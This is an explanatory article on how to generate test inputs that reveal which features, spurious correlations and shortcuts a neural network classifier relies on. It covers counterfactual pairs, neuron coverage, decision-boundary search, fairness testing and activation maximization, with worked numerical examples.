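# Generating test inputs to find out what a neural network has learned and which correlations it relies on

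## What it means for a network to rely on a correlation

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as the name of an object. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the outputs match the correct answers, or labels, in a collection of examples. Training does not specify which properties of the input the network should use. If the cows in the training photographs nearly always stand on grass, a network can learn to detect cows, grass, or some mixture of the two, and still score well. One way to find out which it learned is to build new inputs for that network and see how its output changes.

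The simplest case is a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes. It computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. With only two classes, one logit is enough. Its sign determines the class, and its distance from zero indicates confidence. The network has layers of simple units between its input and output, and the number a unit produces for a given input is called its activation. The gradient of a logit gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the logit would change if that number alone changed slightly.

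Anyone who can read a network's weights, activations and gradients has white-box access to it. Black-box access gives only inputs and outputs, so a tester has to estimate the gradients by changing one number at a time. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) ranked the 9,088 internal controls of an image generator by their influence on a classifier. This took about 5.5 seconds with gradients and about 140 seconds without them, and the top-ranked controls found without gradients changed the classifier's output far less than those found with them.

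### Features, spurious correlations and shortcuts

A feature is any property of an input, such as the shape of an object, the background behind it, or the tone of a text. A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data between a feature and the label that does not hold everywhere the task applies. For example, most cows in the training photos may be standing on grass, but a cow on a beach should still be labeled a cow. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious correlation. A network relies on a feature when changing that feature alone changes its output. Since a correlation is a property of the data and reliance is a property of the network, each needs its own evidence.

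*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, traces spurious correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world, as waterbirds do spend more of their time near water. Others come from how the data was collected, for example when every waterbird picture happens to carry a photographer's signature. Which features matter depends on the task. If the goal were to sort the pictures by habitat, the network should rely on the background, and relying on the bird would be the mistake.

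Researchers define "spurious" in different ways. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) groups 287 papers by what makes a correlation spurious in each. In 44% of the papers, a spurious correlation is one that fails on new data, in 36% one that is irrelevant to the task, in 28% one that does harm, and in 18% one that a person would not use. Some papers fall into more than one group. The definition above belongs to the largest group.

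Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand what people asked him, until investigators found that he was reading the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer when the face was out of sight. Machine-learning researchers use his name for models that reach right answers from the wrong cue, and the best-known example is a horse detector. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both scored very well on horses. One of them, a Fisher vector model (an older technique, not a neural network), relied mainly on a copyright tag that appeared in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. The model's "horse" score weakened markedly when the researchers cut the tag out, and its answer switched from car to horse when they pasted the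 tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari.

The other classifier, a neural network trained on the same photographs, gave virtually the same output when the tag was removed. Its shortcut was the padding added to make images square, which it used to identify aeroplanes because the padding in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. Both models were trained on data containing both cues, so nobody could have told from the dataset alone which cue each model used.

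Hospital X-rays are the other often-cited case, but the evidence needs more careful reading. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so the hospital alone is a strong clue. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a random patient with the disease ranks above a random patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

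Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital and showed that it used the metal tokens technicians place in the corner of the field of view. Retellings often say that the pneumonia detector used such markers too, but that is an inference. It is a reasonable one, given what happened when they rebuilt the training data. With equal pneumonia rates at the two hospitals, the AUC was almost the same on images from those hospitals (0.739) and from Indiana (0.732). When 99% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the two hospitals and dropped to 0.641 on images from Indiana. The detector evidently used something about the hospital, though this experiment doesn't show what.

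DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested reliance more directly by swapping the markers that label the left or right side of the body between an X-ray of a COVID-19 patient and one of someone without the disease. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and they changed significantly more than when random patches of the same size were swapped.

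### A worked example

A model small enough to work out by hand shows why such a test succeeds where an accuracy figure fails. Suppose every image contains either a cow or a camel, on either grass or sand. Write the animal's shape as s, with +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background as b, with +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The label is the shape. Shape and background agree in 95% of the images, and the model's logit for "cow" is 0.5s + 2b. If cows and camels are equally common, there are four kinds of image:

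| Image | s | b | Share of images | Logit | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | +1 | +1 | 47.5% | 2.5 | cow (right) |
| Camel on sand | −1 | −1 | 47.5% | −2.5 | camel (right) |
| Cow on sand | +1 | −1 | 2.5% | −1.5 | camel (wrong) |
| Camel on grass | −1 | +1 | 2.5% | 1.5 | cow (wrong) |

The model scores 95% on held-out data (images from the same source as the training data but not used in training) and 0% on images where the cues disagree. The held-out score alone is not enough to detect this failure, because very different models would get the same score. For example, a model that used only shape but misjudged it at random in one image out of twenty would also score 95%, and it would still score 95% on images of cows on sand.

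In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the same ambiguity with a real network. They trained it to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with that layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once they controlled for location. A rule based on shape, one based on location and one that counted white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have done well on the original test.

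The usual practice of choosing the best of several models on a validation set does not rule out reliance on a spurious correlation. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the validation set often contains the same correlation as the training data. The correlation can also be too rare to noticeably affect average accuracy. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) took training sets of 50,000 or more images and added a fixed noise pattern to a few images from one class. One to three such images could be enough for a network to link the pattern to the class, while accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed.

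To score the model on the disagreeing images, someone must first suspect the background and label it, and if cows and grass appeared together in every photograph, there would be no such images. Data from another source helps only if the correlation doesn't hold there. DeGrave and colleagues' models lost half their predictive performance on outside X-rays. Some of the remaining performance may still have come from a shortcut, because the patients' positioning, one of the cues the models used, was correlated with the disease in both sets.

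A counterfactual pair, two inputs meant to differ in only one feature, avoids the problem. In an image of a cow on grass, replacing the grass with sand lowers the logit by 4, from 2.5 to −1.5, and the probability of "cow" from 92% to 18%, although the animal is the same and the answer should not change. Replacing the cow in the original image with a camel lowers the logit by only 1, from 2.5 to 1.5, and the model still answers "cow" when its answer should change. Because everything else in each pair is constant, the edit must have caused the difference, regardless of how often cows stand on sand in any dataset.

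The gradient contains the same information here. The slope is 2 for background and 0.5 for shape, so flipping each from −1 to +1, a distance of 2, changes the output by 4 and 1 respectively. But real networks take pixels as input, and no single pixel is "the background". The slope for a small change also may not predict the effect of a large one. Much of the work in generating tests is getting from pixels to features a person would recognise.

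A model can give the background four times the weight it gives shape even when shape predicts the label perfectly, and real networks behave this way too. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) notes cases in which networks rely more on the less predictive of two features, and uses the term "availability" for whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than the feature's statistics alone would suggest. A network can also ignore a correlation in its training data. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images where colour matched the label 90% of the time. With enough training data, flipping the colour made no difference to its predictions.

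A text classifier may also ignore some of the correlations in its training data. In a standard collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" goes with the label "contradiction", but that alone doesn't show that a model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found ten such surface patterns, used a language model to remove each one from many examples without changing the meaning, and tested whether the average prediction shifted. BERT, a widely used language model, relied on nine of the ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a closely related model trained on the same sentence pairs, relied on six.

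### The formal definition

Chen and colleagues define reliance on a correlation precisely. Let x and x′ be two inputs that differ only in a feature φ, and let F_t(x) be the network's logit for class t.

- φ is task-relevant if at least one such pair has two different correct labels.
- φ is task-irrelevant if the two inputs have the same correct label in every such pair.
- A task-irrelevant φ is spurious if, for at least one such pair, |F_t(x′) − F_t(x)| > τ, where τ is a threshold that the tester sets in advance.

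In their experiments on spurious features, they set τ to 40% of the original logit's size. For the cow on grass, τ is therefore 1, and replacing the grass changes the logit by 4, so the background is spurious for this model. The definition does not mention the training data, so a feature that affects the network's output this much would count even if it had never correlated with a label. In the terms used above, the definition identifies reliance on a task-irrelevant feature.

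A single pair of inputs is enough to meet this definition. Suppose changing the background moves a network's logit by 4 in one image out of a thousand and has no effect in the other 999. The background is spurious by the definition, although the average change is 0.004. This makes the definition useful for finding failures, because even one failure matters in a hospital, but it would be badly misleading as a description of how the network generally decides.

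Goyal and colleagues define an average instead. Their causal concept effect is the mean output when one sets the feature to be present, minus the mean output when one sets it to be absent:

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, and "do" means that someone changes the feature C and leaves the rest of the image alone, rather than selecting images that already have the feature. In the worked example, the average logit differs by 4.9 between the existing grass and sand images and by 4.6 between the cow and camel images, so background and shape look about equally important. The two differences are similar because most of the cows are on grass and most of the camels are on sand. Changing one feature at a time gives a difference of 4 for background and 1 for shape.

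An average can hide reliance when effects cancel. If a background raised the logit by 4 in half the images and lowered it by 4 in the other half, the average effect would be zero even though the network responded to the background every time. Yang and colleagues therefore use a spurious score, the fraction of test images in which adding the pattern raises the probability of the target class by more than a threshold. For the network with one sensitive image in a thousand, such a score would be at most 0.1%. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) count only inputs whose predicted class switches to the one associated with the cue. They treat a model as reliant if the share of such inputs is above 0.85 and as normal if it is below 0.1.

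How much a feature affects the output also doesn't determine whether relying on it is a problem, since people use context too. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) calls a spurious feature harmful only when it is enough by itself to make the network predict the class, as when a network classifies a picture of a bird feeder with no bird in it as "hummingbird".

### Contained, credited and causal

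"What has the network learned?" can mean at least three things, and the methods that answer them are different.

Asking what a network has learned can mean asking what information it contains. Suppose the cow-and-camel model has one internal unit whose activation equals s and another whose activation equals b. The network then contains both features, even if the weight on b is zero and the background has no influence on the output. Researchers look for such information with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations, though *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that a probe can reach high accuracy through a feature that merely correlates with the one it is supposed to detect.

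Reliance can also refer to how much each part of a particular input contributes to the output. For the cow on grass, the logit of 2.5 is the sum of 0.5 from shape and 2 from background. Attribution methods divide the outputs of real networks in a similar way, though the divisions are rarely so neat. Adebayo and colleagues found that such methods can point to a spurious cue in a model that does not rely on it.

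One can also ask what would change the output. This is the question of reliance, and generated tests address it directly. In the linear example, assigning credit and testing for change give the same answer, but in other models they can differ. Take a model with logit 2·max(s, b), which answers "cow" if it finds either a cow or grass. For a cow on grass, swapping only the background or only the animal has no effect, because either cue is enough to keep the logit at 2. For a camel on sand, changing the sand to grass moves the logit from −2 to 2. A single pair of inputs can therefore establish that a network relies on a feature if the output changes, but a pair with no change leaves the question open.

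### How a generated test works

Methods for generating tests differ widely, but most follow the same four steps: choose what to vary, build the input, decide whether the response is a failure, and name the feature responsible.

White-box access helps most in choosing what to vary, because gradients can identify the few changes, out of thousands, that are likely to affect the output. Without gradients, a tester has to start from a guess about what the network might be using, or search blindly.

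Building the input means making the intended change and no others, which is difficult. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used a generator to add a single disease to real chest X-rays, and radiologists judged 93% of the results realistic. Current diagnostic models then raised their scores for diseases the generator had not been asked to add, which looks like reliance on the wrong evidence. But for most conditions other than an enlarged heart, the radiologists also saw an enlarged heart in 35–50% of the edited images, so a model that reports one in those images may be right.

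A test oracle is the rule that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Generated images, unlike ordinary test images, do not come with labels, so the oracle has to be based on what the tester knows about the edit. Chen and colleagues use two rules. If the edit changes a task-irrelevant feature, the output should stay the same, and a shift larger than τ is a failure. If the edit changes a task-relevant feature, the output may well change, so they relabel the new image and compare the network's answer with the new label.

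Occasionally, mathematics guarantees that an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) studied models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they compare, so stretching the values without reordering them cannot change which algorithm does better. Yet the predictions changed, and the share of variation that the model explained fell from 0.85 to 0.23, below the 0.45 of a model that used only measurements that stretching doesn't change. Edits to photographs seldom come with such a proof, so a person or another model has to judge whether the original label is still correct.

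The last step, naming the feature that changed, is easy to take for granted. Ravuru and Srivastava write each candidate feature as a short program that returns true or false for any text, so they can at least check that an edit removed it. For images, someone usually looks at the pair and describes what changed, and that description is a hypothesis. Replacing grass with sand also replaces green with yellow, so a network that responds to the swap may be using only the background's colour. Testing it on a cow on dry yellow grass would help show whether it relies on grass or colour.

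## Searching for inputs that activate new neurons or lie near a decision boundary

Software engineers judge a test suite (a set of test inputs) partly by its code coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that run during the tests. A fault in a line that never runs cannot show up, so engineers add inputs until most lines have run. Engineers who adapted this idea to neural networks had to change it, because a network's code performs much the same arithmetic on every input. Pei and colleagues, who built the testing system *DeepXplore*, found that ten randomly picked inputs ran all of the code in each of fifteen networks. They instead counted active units, called neurons in this literature, because inputs differ in which units they activate.

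### Neuron coverage

The neuron coverage of a test suite T is the share of the network's neurons that at least one input in the suite activates:

NC(T, t) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

Here N is the set of neurons, out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, and t is a threshold that the tester chooses. Suppose a small cow-and-camel network has four neurons, each responding to one property of the image, and t is 0.5:

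| Test image | Cow shape | Camel shape | Grass | Sand | Coverage of the suite so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2/4 = 50% |
| Camel on sand | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4/4 = 100% |

With t at 0.85, the same two images would cover only half the neurons, so a coverage figure means little without its threshold.

The example also shows a more serious weakness, which is that a suite with full coverage can miss a shortcut. If the network gives the background four times the weight of the shape, it classifies both images correctly. An image of a cow on sand would expose the shortcut, but adding it cannot raise coverage, which is already full. *DeepXplore* motivates coverage with a similar case, in which a network mistakes a face for a car when its "nose" and "red" neurons are active together, as they might be for a clown. That failure comes from a combination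 of neurons, but the coverage formula counts each neuron separately.

### How DeepXplore builds a test

DeepXplore needs several networks trained for the same task and an unlabelled seed image that they all put in the same class, say "car". It picks one network j at random and changes the image to increase

Σ(k≠j) p_k(x) − λ₁·p_j(x) + λ₂·a_n(x)

where p_k(x) is the probability that network k gives to "car" and a_n(x) is the activation of a neuron n that no test has activated yet. The first two terms reward disagreement. If three networks start at 0.9 each and λ₁ is 1, these terms add up to 0.9. If the image changes so that the chosen network drops to 0.2 while the others stay at 0.85 and 0.8, they add up to 1.45. The last term rewards new coverage, and λ₂ sets how much that counts against disagreement.

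The search uses gradient ascent. It computes how the whole expression would change with each pixel, adjusts the pixel values slightly to increase it, and repeats, choosing another inactive neuron at each step. Training uses the same kind of calculation to change the weights instead of the input. To keep the images plausible, DeepXplore restricts each step to one type of change: making the whole image lighter or darker, covering part of it with a rectangle, or adding small black rectangles that imitate dirt on a lens.

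The system uses disagreement between networks as its test oracle. If one network classifies an image as a face and the others still classify it as a car, at least one of them is wrong, so nobody has to label the image. The system found thousands of such inputs, taking about a second on a laptop for each. In one case, a self-driving network correctly steered left on the original image but steered right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version. The generated inputs also had about 34% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random test inputs.

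Disagreement between networks is a weak way to detect shortcuts, though. Networks trained on the same photographs may all have learned to recognize cows by the grass around them, in which case they will all call a cow on sand a camel and the test will pass. In the guardrail case, the testers could attribute the failure to brightness only because they had restricted the search to changes in brightness. A search that could change pixels more freely would produce a failing image with no obvious explanation.

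### Does higher coverage make better tests?

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the assumption behind coverage-guided search. They used two standard adversarial attacks, which search for a small change to the pixels that makes a network answer wrongly. They added a term to each attack to reward spreading activation more evenly across a layer, which tends to raise coverage, and varied the term's weight from 0 to 100,000. They generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, using eight networks, including two that predict steering angles.

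They then correlated coverage with three qualities of a suite: how often the attacks succeeded, how natural the images looked according to two standard scores, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. Two attacks, eight networks and four coverage thresholds gave 64 results for the success rate, and they report 64 for each of the other qualities as well:

| Quality of the suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
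|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The average attack success rate was 65% without the extra term and 35% at its highest weight. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage makes it harder to build an effective test suite, but they do not consider coverage useless.

There is strong evidence that coverage is a poor target, but the evidence that it does harm is mixed. Most of the correlations with attack success were weak, and some networks showed clearly positive ones. Part of the drop from 65% to 35% may also have little to do with coverage, because adding any second objective to an attack will probably make it less successful at the first. A "defect" in this study is a successful attack, which need not involve any feature a person would recognise.

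Other researchers had raised similar doubts. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated one of the earlier critiques with four datasets and nine networks. Gradient-based attacks again found more failures than coverage-guided search. Retraining on inputs that had raised coverage improved the networks no more than retraining on inputs that had not. However, retraining on the failures found by either method did not fix those found by the other. The two methods evidently find different weaknesses, which is a reason to keep both.

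Later measures were designed to be more informative than a count of which neurons have ever been active. One divides the range of activations that each neuron showed on the training data into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts activations outside that range. A third records which neurons are the most active in each layer and counts the distinct patterns. In the example above, the third measure would treat a cow on sand as new, because the cow-shape and sand neurons had not been among the most active at the same time before.

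A more recent measure, neural coverage or NLC, looks at how activations are distributed and vary together. *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared four test generators and found that NLC ranked them in the same order as the variety of mistakes they exposed. This is encouraging, but four generators is a small sample, and the sizes of the scores are hard to interpret. On one network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the paper's own generator scored 18,667 and an older one scored 21, yet each exposed about 71 kinds of mistake.

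### Inputs near a decision boundary

A decision boundary is the set of inputs where a network's answer switches from one class to another. Inputs near it are useful because small changes to them can change the answer, and in a simple model they also show what the network relies on. Suppose shape s and background b in the cow-and-camel model can take any value between −1 and 1, so that an image can show an animal halfway between the two or a patchy mixture of grass and sand. The logit for "cow" is still 0.5s + 2b, and the boundary lies where it equals zero. A clear cow (s = 1) is on the boundary when b = −0.25, where the ground is slightly more sand than grass. If the model used only shape, the boundary would lie at s = 0, where the animal is halfway between a cow and a camel, whatever the background.

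The point on the boundary nearest to a cow on grass (s = 1, b = 1) is about s = 0.71, b = −0.18. The background changes by 1.18 and the shape by 0.29, a ratio of four to one, which is also the ratio of their weights. The shortest path to the boundary therefore shows how much the model relies on each feature, but only because we know which coordinate represents shape and which represents background.

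Changing pixels directly is a poor way to search for inputs near a decision boundary, since the nearest boundary point usually looks like the original image with some noise added. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, therefore search the latent space of a generator, the space of number lists from which it produces images. Their method, SINVAD, uses a variational autoencoder, in which one network turns an image into such a list and another turns the list back into an image. SINVAD makes many random variations of a seed image's list, rejects those that leave the classifier's answer unchanged, and generates new variations from the remaining ones closest to the seed.

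On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the classifier's two highest probabilities differed by an average of 0.064 for SINVAD's images and 0.996 for ordinary test images. People also found SINVAD's images ambiguous. When asked how much each image resembled each of two classes, they rated SINVAD's version the most confusing of four images from the same seed in 55% of cases for handwritten digits and 58% for handwritten letters. This shows that the search stays close to realistic images, but it also limits what the images reveal about the network, because a network that gives 7 and 9 about equal probability has made no mistake if the digit really is halfway between them.

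Kang and colleagues learned more by counting how often the search succeeds. They deliberately mixed up some training labels between pairs of digits such as 0 and 1, then tried to turn images of one digit into images that the classifier took for the other. With up to 10% of the labels mixed up, the success rate correlated more strongly with the amount of mixing (0.88) than ordinary test error did (0.53). The method can therefore show which pair of classes the network has learned to confuse, but not which feature causes the confusion.

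*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents a more selective search tool called Mimicry. Given a seed image, Mimicry finds the class to which the network assigns the second-highest probability and uses a StyleGAN to generate an example of that class. It then blends the two images' latent coordinates until the network gives both classes nearly equal probability. The StyleGAN has separate groups of coordinates for coarse properties such as shape and perspective, for texture, and for colour, and Mimicry chooses a separate blending weight for each layer. It needs only black-box access to the network's output probabilities.

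On five image datasets, Mimicry generated images closer to the decision boundary than SINVAD or DeepJanus did, and more of its images were valid. DeepJanus is an older tool that makes random changes to a simplified description of an input. Mimicry's blending weights give a rough clue to what the network relies on. If blending only the colour layers changes the prediction, that suggests the network relies on colour. But one layer carries many properties, and blending a car with a truck changes several of them together. Chen, Weissl and Stocco later used Mimicry as a baseline for their method of changing one generator control at a time.

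Both tools are also limited by gaps in their generator's training data. Kang and colleagues warn that a generator trained on few faces from some group will rarely produce such faces. For the same reason, a generator trained on photographs in which nearly every cow stands on grass will rarely produce a cow on sand, the image needed to test whether a network relies on grass to recognize cows.

### Steering the search with suspicious neurons or explanations

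Many random changes are wasted, so some tools use the network's internals to choose better ones. SUNTest, a generator by Guo and colleagues, adapts a debugging technique that flags program lines that run mostly in failing tests. It counts how often each neuron near the output is active when the network classifies training images correctly and when it misclassifies them. It treats neurons that are active mainly during mistakes as "suspicious". SUNTest then rotates, blurs, brightens or otherwise alters seed images, keeping the changes that increase the suspicious neurons' activations or make the image unlike earlier failures.

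To check that these neurons contribute to mistakes, Guo and colleagues reversed the signs of their weights. Reversing the most suspicious tenth lowered the error rate by an average of 2.9 percentage points on mixtures of ordinary and attacked images. Reversing many more raised the error rate, because the same neurons also contribute to correct answers. SUNTest uses these neurons to guide test generation. Averaged over eight networks, it found between 18% and 163% more failures than three earlier tools, and between 22% and 99% more types of failure.

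A "type of failure" here is a pair of true and predicted classes, such as a 3 that the network reads as a 5. Ten classes allow 90 types, and a suite could include all of them without revealing whether a stroke's thickness, its slant or a speck in the corner misled the network. Of the four tools, SUNTest also produced the images least similar to real ones.

*XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues) uses the scores from an attribution method to choose which parts of an input to change. For a handwritten digit, it represents the strokes as curves with adjustable control points. It moves a point near a high-scoring region towards the centre of that region, and repeats until the network misclassifies the digit. After 200 rounds, it had caused misclassifications for 77% of the digits, compared with 15% for DeepJanus, which moves points at random. For film reviews, XMutant replaces high-scoring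 words with synonyms or adds synonyms beside them. This changed the predicted sentiment of up to 76% of the reviews within 100 rounds, compared with 32% for random choices.

The digit experiments suggest that the attribution scores help more in deciding where to move a point than in choosing which point to move. When XMutant used the scores to choose points but moved them in random directions, it succeeded on only 21–27% of digits after 200 rounds. The scores may not explain all of the benefit from direction, because random steps partly cancel out while steps towards a centre add up. A comparison with consistent steps in an arbitrary direction would help separate the effect of the scores from the effect of moving consistently.

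XMutant's failures are easier to interpret than SUNTest's because a person can see which words or strokes changed. However, they still result from many small edits, and some may not be real failures, because human judges thought only about 70% of the altered digits still showed the original number.

### Pairs that differ only in a protected attribute

Sorting activations by class can also suggest a correlation that the network may rely on. In *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2020) recorded how often each neuron was active for each class and measured the distance between these profiles. In one network, the profile for "baby" was much closer to "woman" than to "man", and the network often labelled a man with a baby as a woman. This is good reason to suspect that the network relies on the correlation, but their tool generates no new images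 to test it. One test would be to remove the baby from such a picture and check whether the label changes.

White-box fairness testing makes this kind of controlled change to tables of personal data, where each feature has its own column. The tester names a protected attribute, such as sex or race, that should not affect the decision. *Latent Imitator* (2023) defines an individual discriminatory pair as two people who differ only in protected attributes but receive different decisions from the model. This counterfactual pair has a built-in oracle, because the two decisions should match whatever the right decision is.

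Pairs of applicants who differ only in sex but get different decisions can be hard to find by chance. Suppose a lending model approves a loan when its logit, r + 0.3g, is positive, where g is +1 for men and −1 for women and r summarises everything else about the applicant. For someone with r = 2, the logit is 2.3 as a man and 1.7 as a woman, so the model approves the loan either way. With r = 0.1, the logits are 0.4 and −0.2, so only the man gets the loan. The decision depends on sex only when r is between −0.3 and 0.3, close to the decision boundary.

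*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) looks for such cases by taking a person from the data, trying every combination of protected attribute values, and checking whether the decision changes. If the decision stays the same, the method uses the gradient of the model's loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) to guide changes to the person's record, then checks again. *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (2021) adds a way to reuse information from earlier steps. It first collects a varied set of discriminatory cases, then searches around each of them. It found 19% more cases than the best previous method and ran more than twice as fast. Retraining on these cases reduced the measured discrimination by 80%.

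The search deliberately looks where decisions are easiest to change, so the number of pairs it finds doesn't estimate how many real applicants a model treats unfairly. It can also generate unlikely applicants, which is why *Latent Imitator* aims for cases that could plausibly occur in the population. Finally, requiring a changed decision misses some of the model's reliance on an attribute. In the lending example, changing sex moves the logit by 0.6 for every applicant, even when the decision stays the same, so comparing any one applicant's logits before and after the change would reveal the dependence.

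A model can also pass the test while using a stand-in for the protected attribute. If it ignores sex but penalises a job title held almost entirely by women, changing only the "sex" column has no effect. The tester would have to suspect the job title and vary that too. But when a pair fails, the cause is clear because only the protected attribute differs. Photographs have no such columns to vary separately, and coverage and boundary searches usually change many properties of an image together. These searches can find thousands of failures in an image classifier, but the failures alone do not show which property was responsible.

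## Synthesising inputs that excite a chosen part of the network

A tester can choose one part of the network, such as a unit or a logit, and build an input that activates it as strongly as possible. Researchers call this feature visualization or activation maximization. If the image built for a unit is full of grass blades, the unit probably responds to grass. The method needs white-box access because the search follows the gradient of the chosen activation.

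### The objective and the search

Let f(x) be the activation of the chosen unit on input x. The search looks for

x* = argmax [f(x) − λR(x)]

where R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty might, for example, add up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For images, the search is gradient ascent, as in DeepXplore, except that it starts from random noise instead of a seed image.

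Without the penalty, each step is x ← x + η·∂f/∂x, where η is the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that this search finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve. So different starting noise can lead to different pictures of the same unit. The target can also be a logit or a channel (a set of units that apply the same filter at every position in the image).

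The cow-and-camel model shows how much the picture depends on the search settings. Its logit for "cow" is 0.5s + 2b, where shape s and background b can each lie between −1 and 1. Starting from s = 0 and b = 0, five gradient steps with step size 0.1 lead to s = 0.25 and b = 1, a clear field of grass with a faint cow. If the search continues, s also rises to 1 and the picture becomes an ordinary cow on grass. Subtracting the penalty s² + b² from the logit would make the search settle at the faint cow instead. The picture with the faint cow roughly reflects how much the model relies on each feature, whereas the ordinary cow on grass makes the two features look equally important.

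Real images have far more coordinates, which is why an unconstrained search produces noise. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose moving any one of them by 1% of its range changes the activation by 0.00001. Moving each of them in the direction that increases the activation would then raise it by about 1.5, and a person would hardly notice the change to the image. Adversarial attacks exploit the same effect. After many such steps the unit is extremely active, but the image is a fine-grained pattern that nobody can interpret.

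### What each constraint adds

The most widely used constraints come from a 2017 method by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, which *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) describes and builds on. Before each step, the method randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image. The search therefore has to find patterns that still work when the image moves slightly, which rules out patterns that depend on the exact position of every pixel.

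The method also describes the image by the strengths of waves of different widths (a Fourier parameterization) instead of by its pixels, so each number controls a pattern that stretches across the whole image. Every picture is still possible, but this changes which ones the search reaches easily and reduces fine-grained noise. An additional penalty or filter can suppress sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

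A generator is a stronger constraint, because a search over its latent coordinates, like SINVAD's, can produce only images that the generator can make. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random numbers into an image by removing noise over many steps, guided by an encoded text description. The method adds no randomness after the start, so the starting numbers and text encodings determine the final image. Gradients can then pass from the chosen neuron back through the image and every denoising step. The search adjusts the starting numbers and a separate text encoding for each step, so nobody has to describe in words what the neuron responds to.

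The starting point still matters. Augustin and colleagues have a vision-language model list the objects in the training images that most activate the neuron, generate pictures of each object, and start from the object whose pictures activate the neuron most on average. In one classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they found four neurons that all responded to some kind of water. Each was strongly active for its own kind but not for the images generated for the other three neurons. That distinction would be hard to make by looking at training photographs, because they differ in many other ways.

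Every constraint also adds something that did not come from the network. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed penalties can introduce biases, and that methods that go through text prompts lose information, especially for units deep inside the network. Its method, EnergyDPS, is meant to avoid that loss. With a generator, it can be hard to tell whether a detail appears because the neuron responds to it or because the generator usually produces it.

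Synthesised images can show what a unit responds to even when the available photographs don't contain it. Searching a large collection for the photographs that activate the unit most can fail in that case. Bykov and colleagues give the example of a unit in CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, that responds to "Star Wars" imagery. ImageNet contains no such pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most suggest something else, while the synthesised image shows the theme. This advantage is important when looking for unsuspected shortcuts, because the cue may be missing from the available test data.

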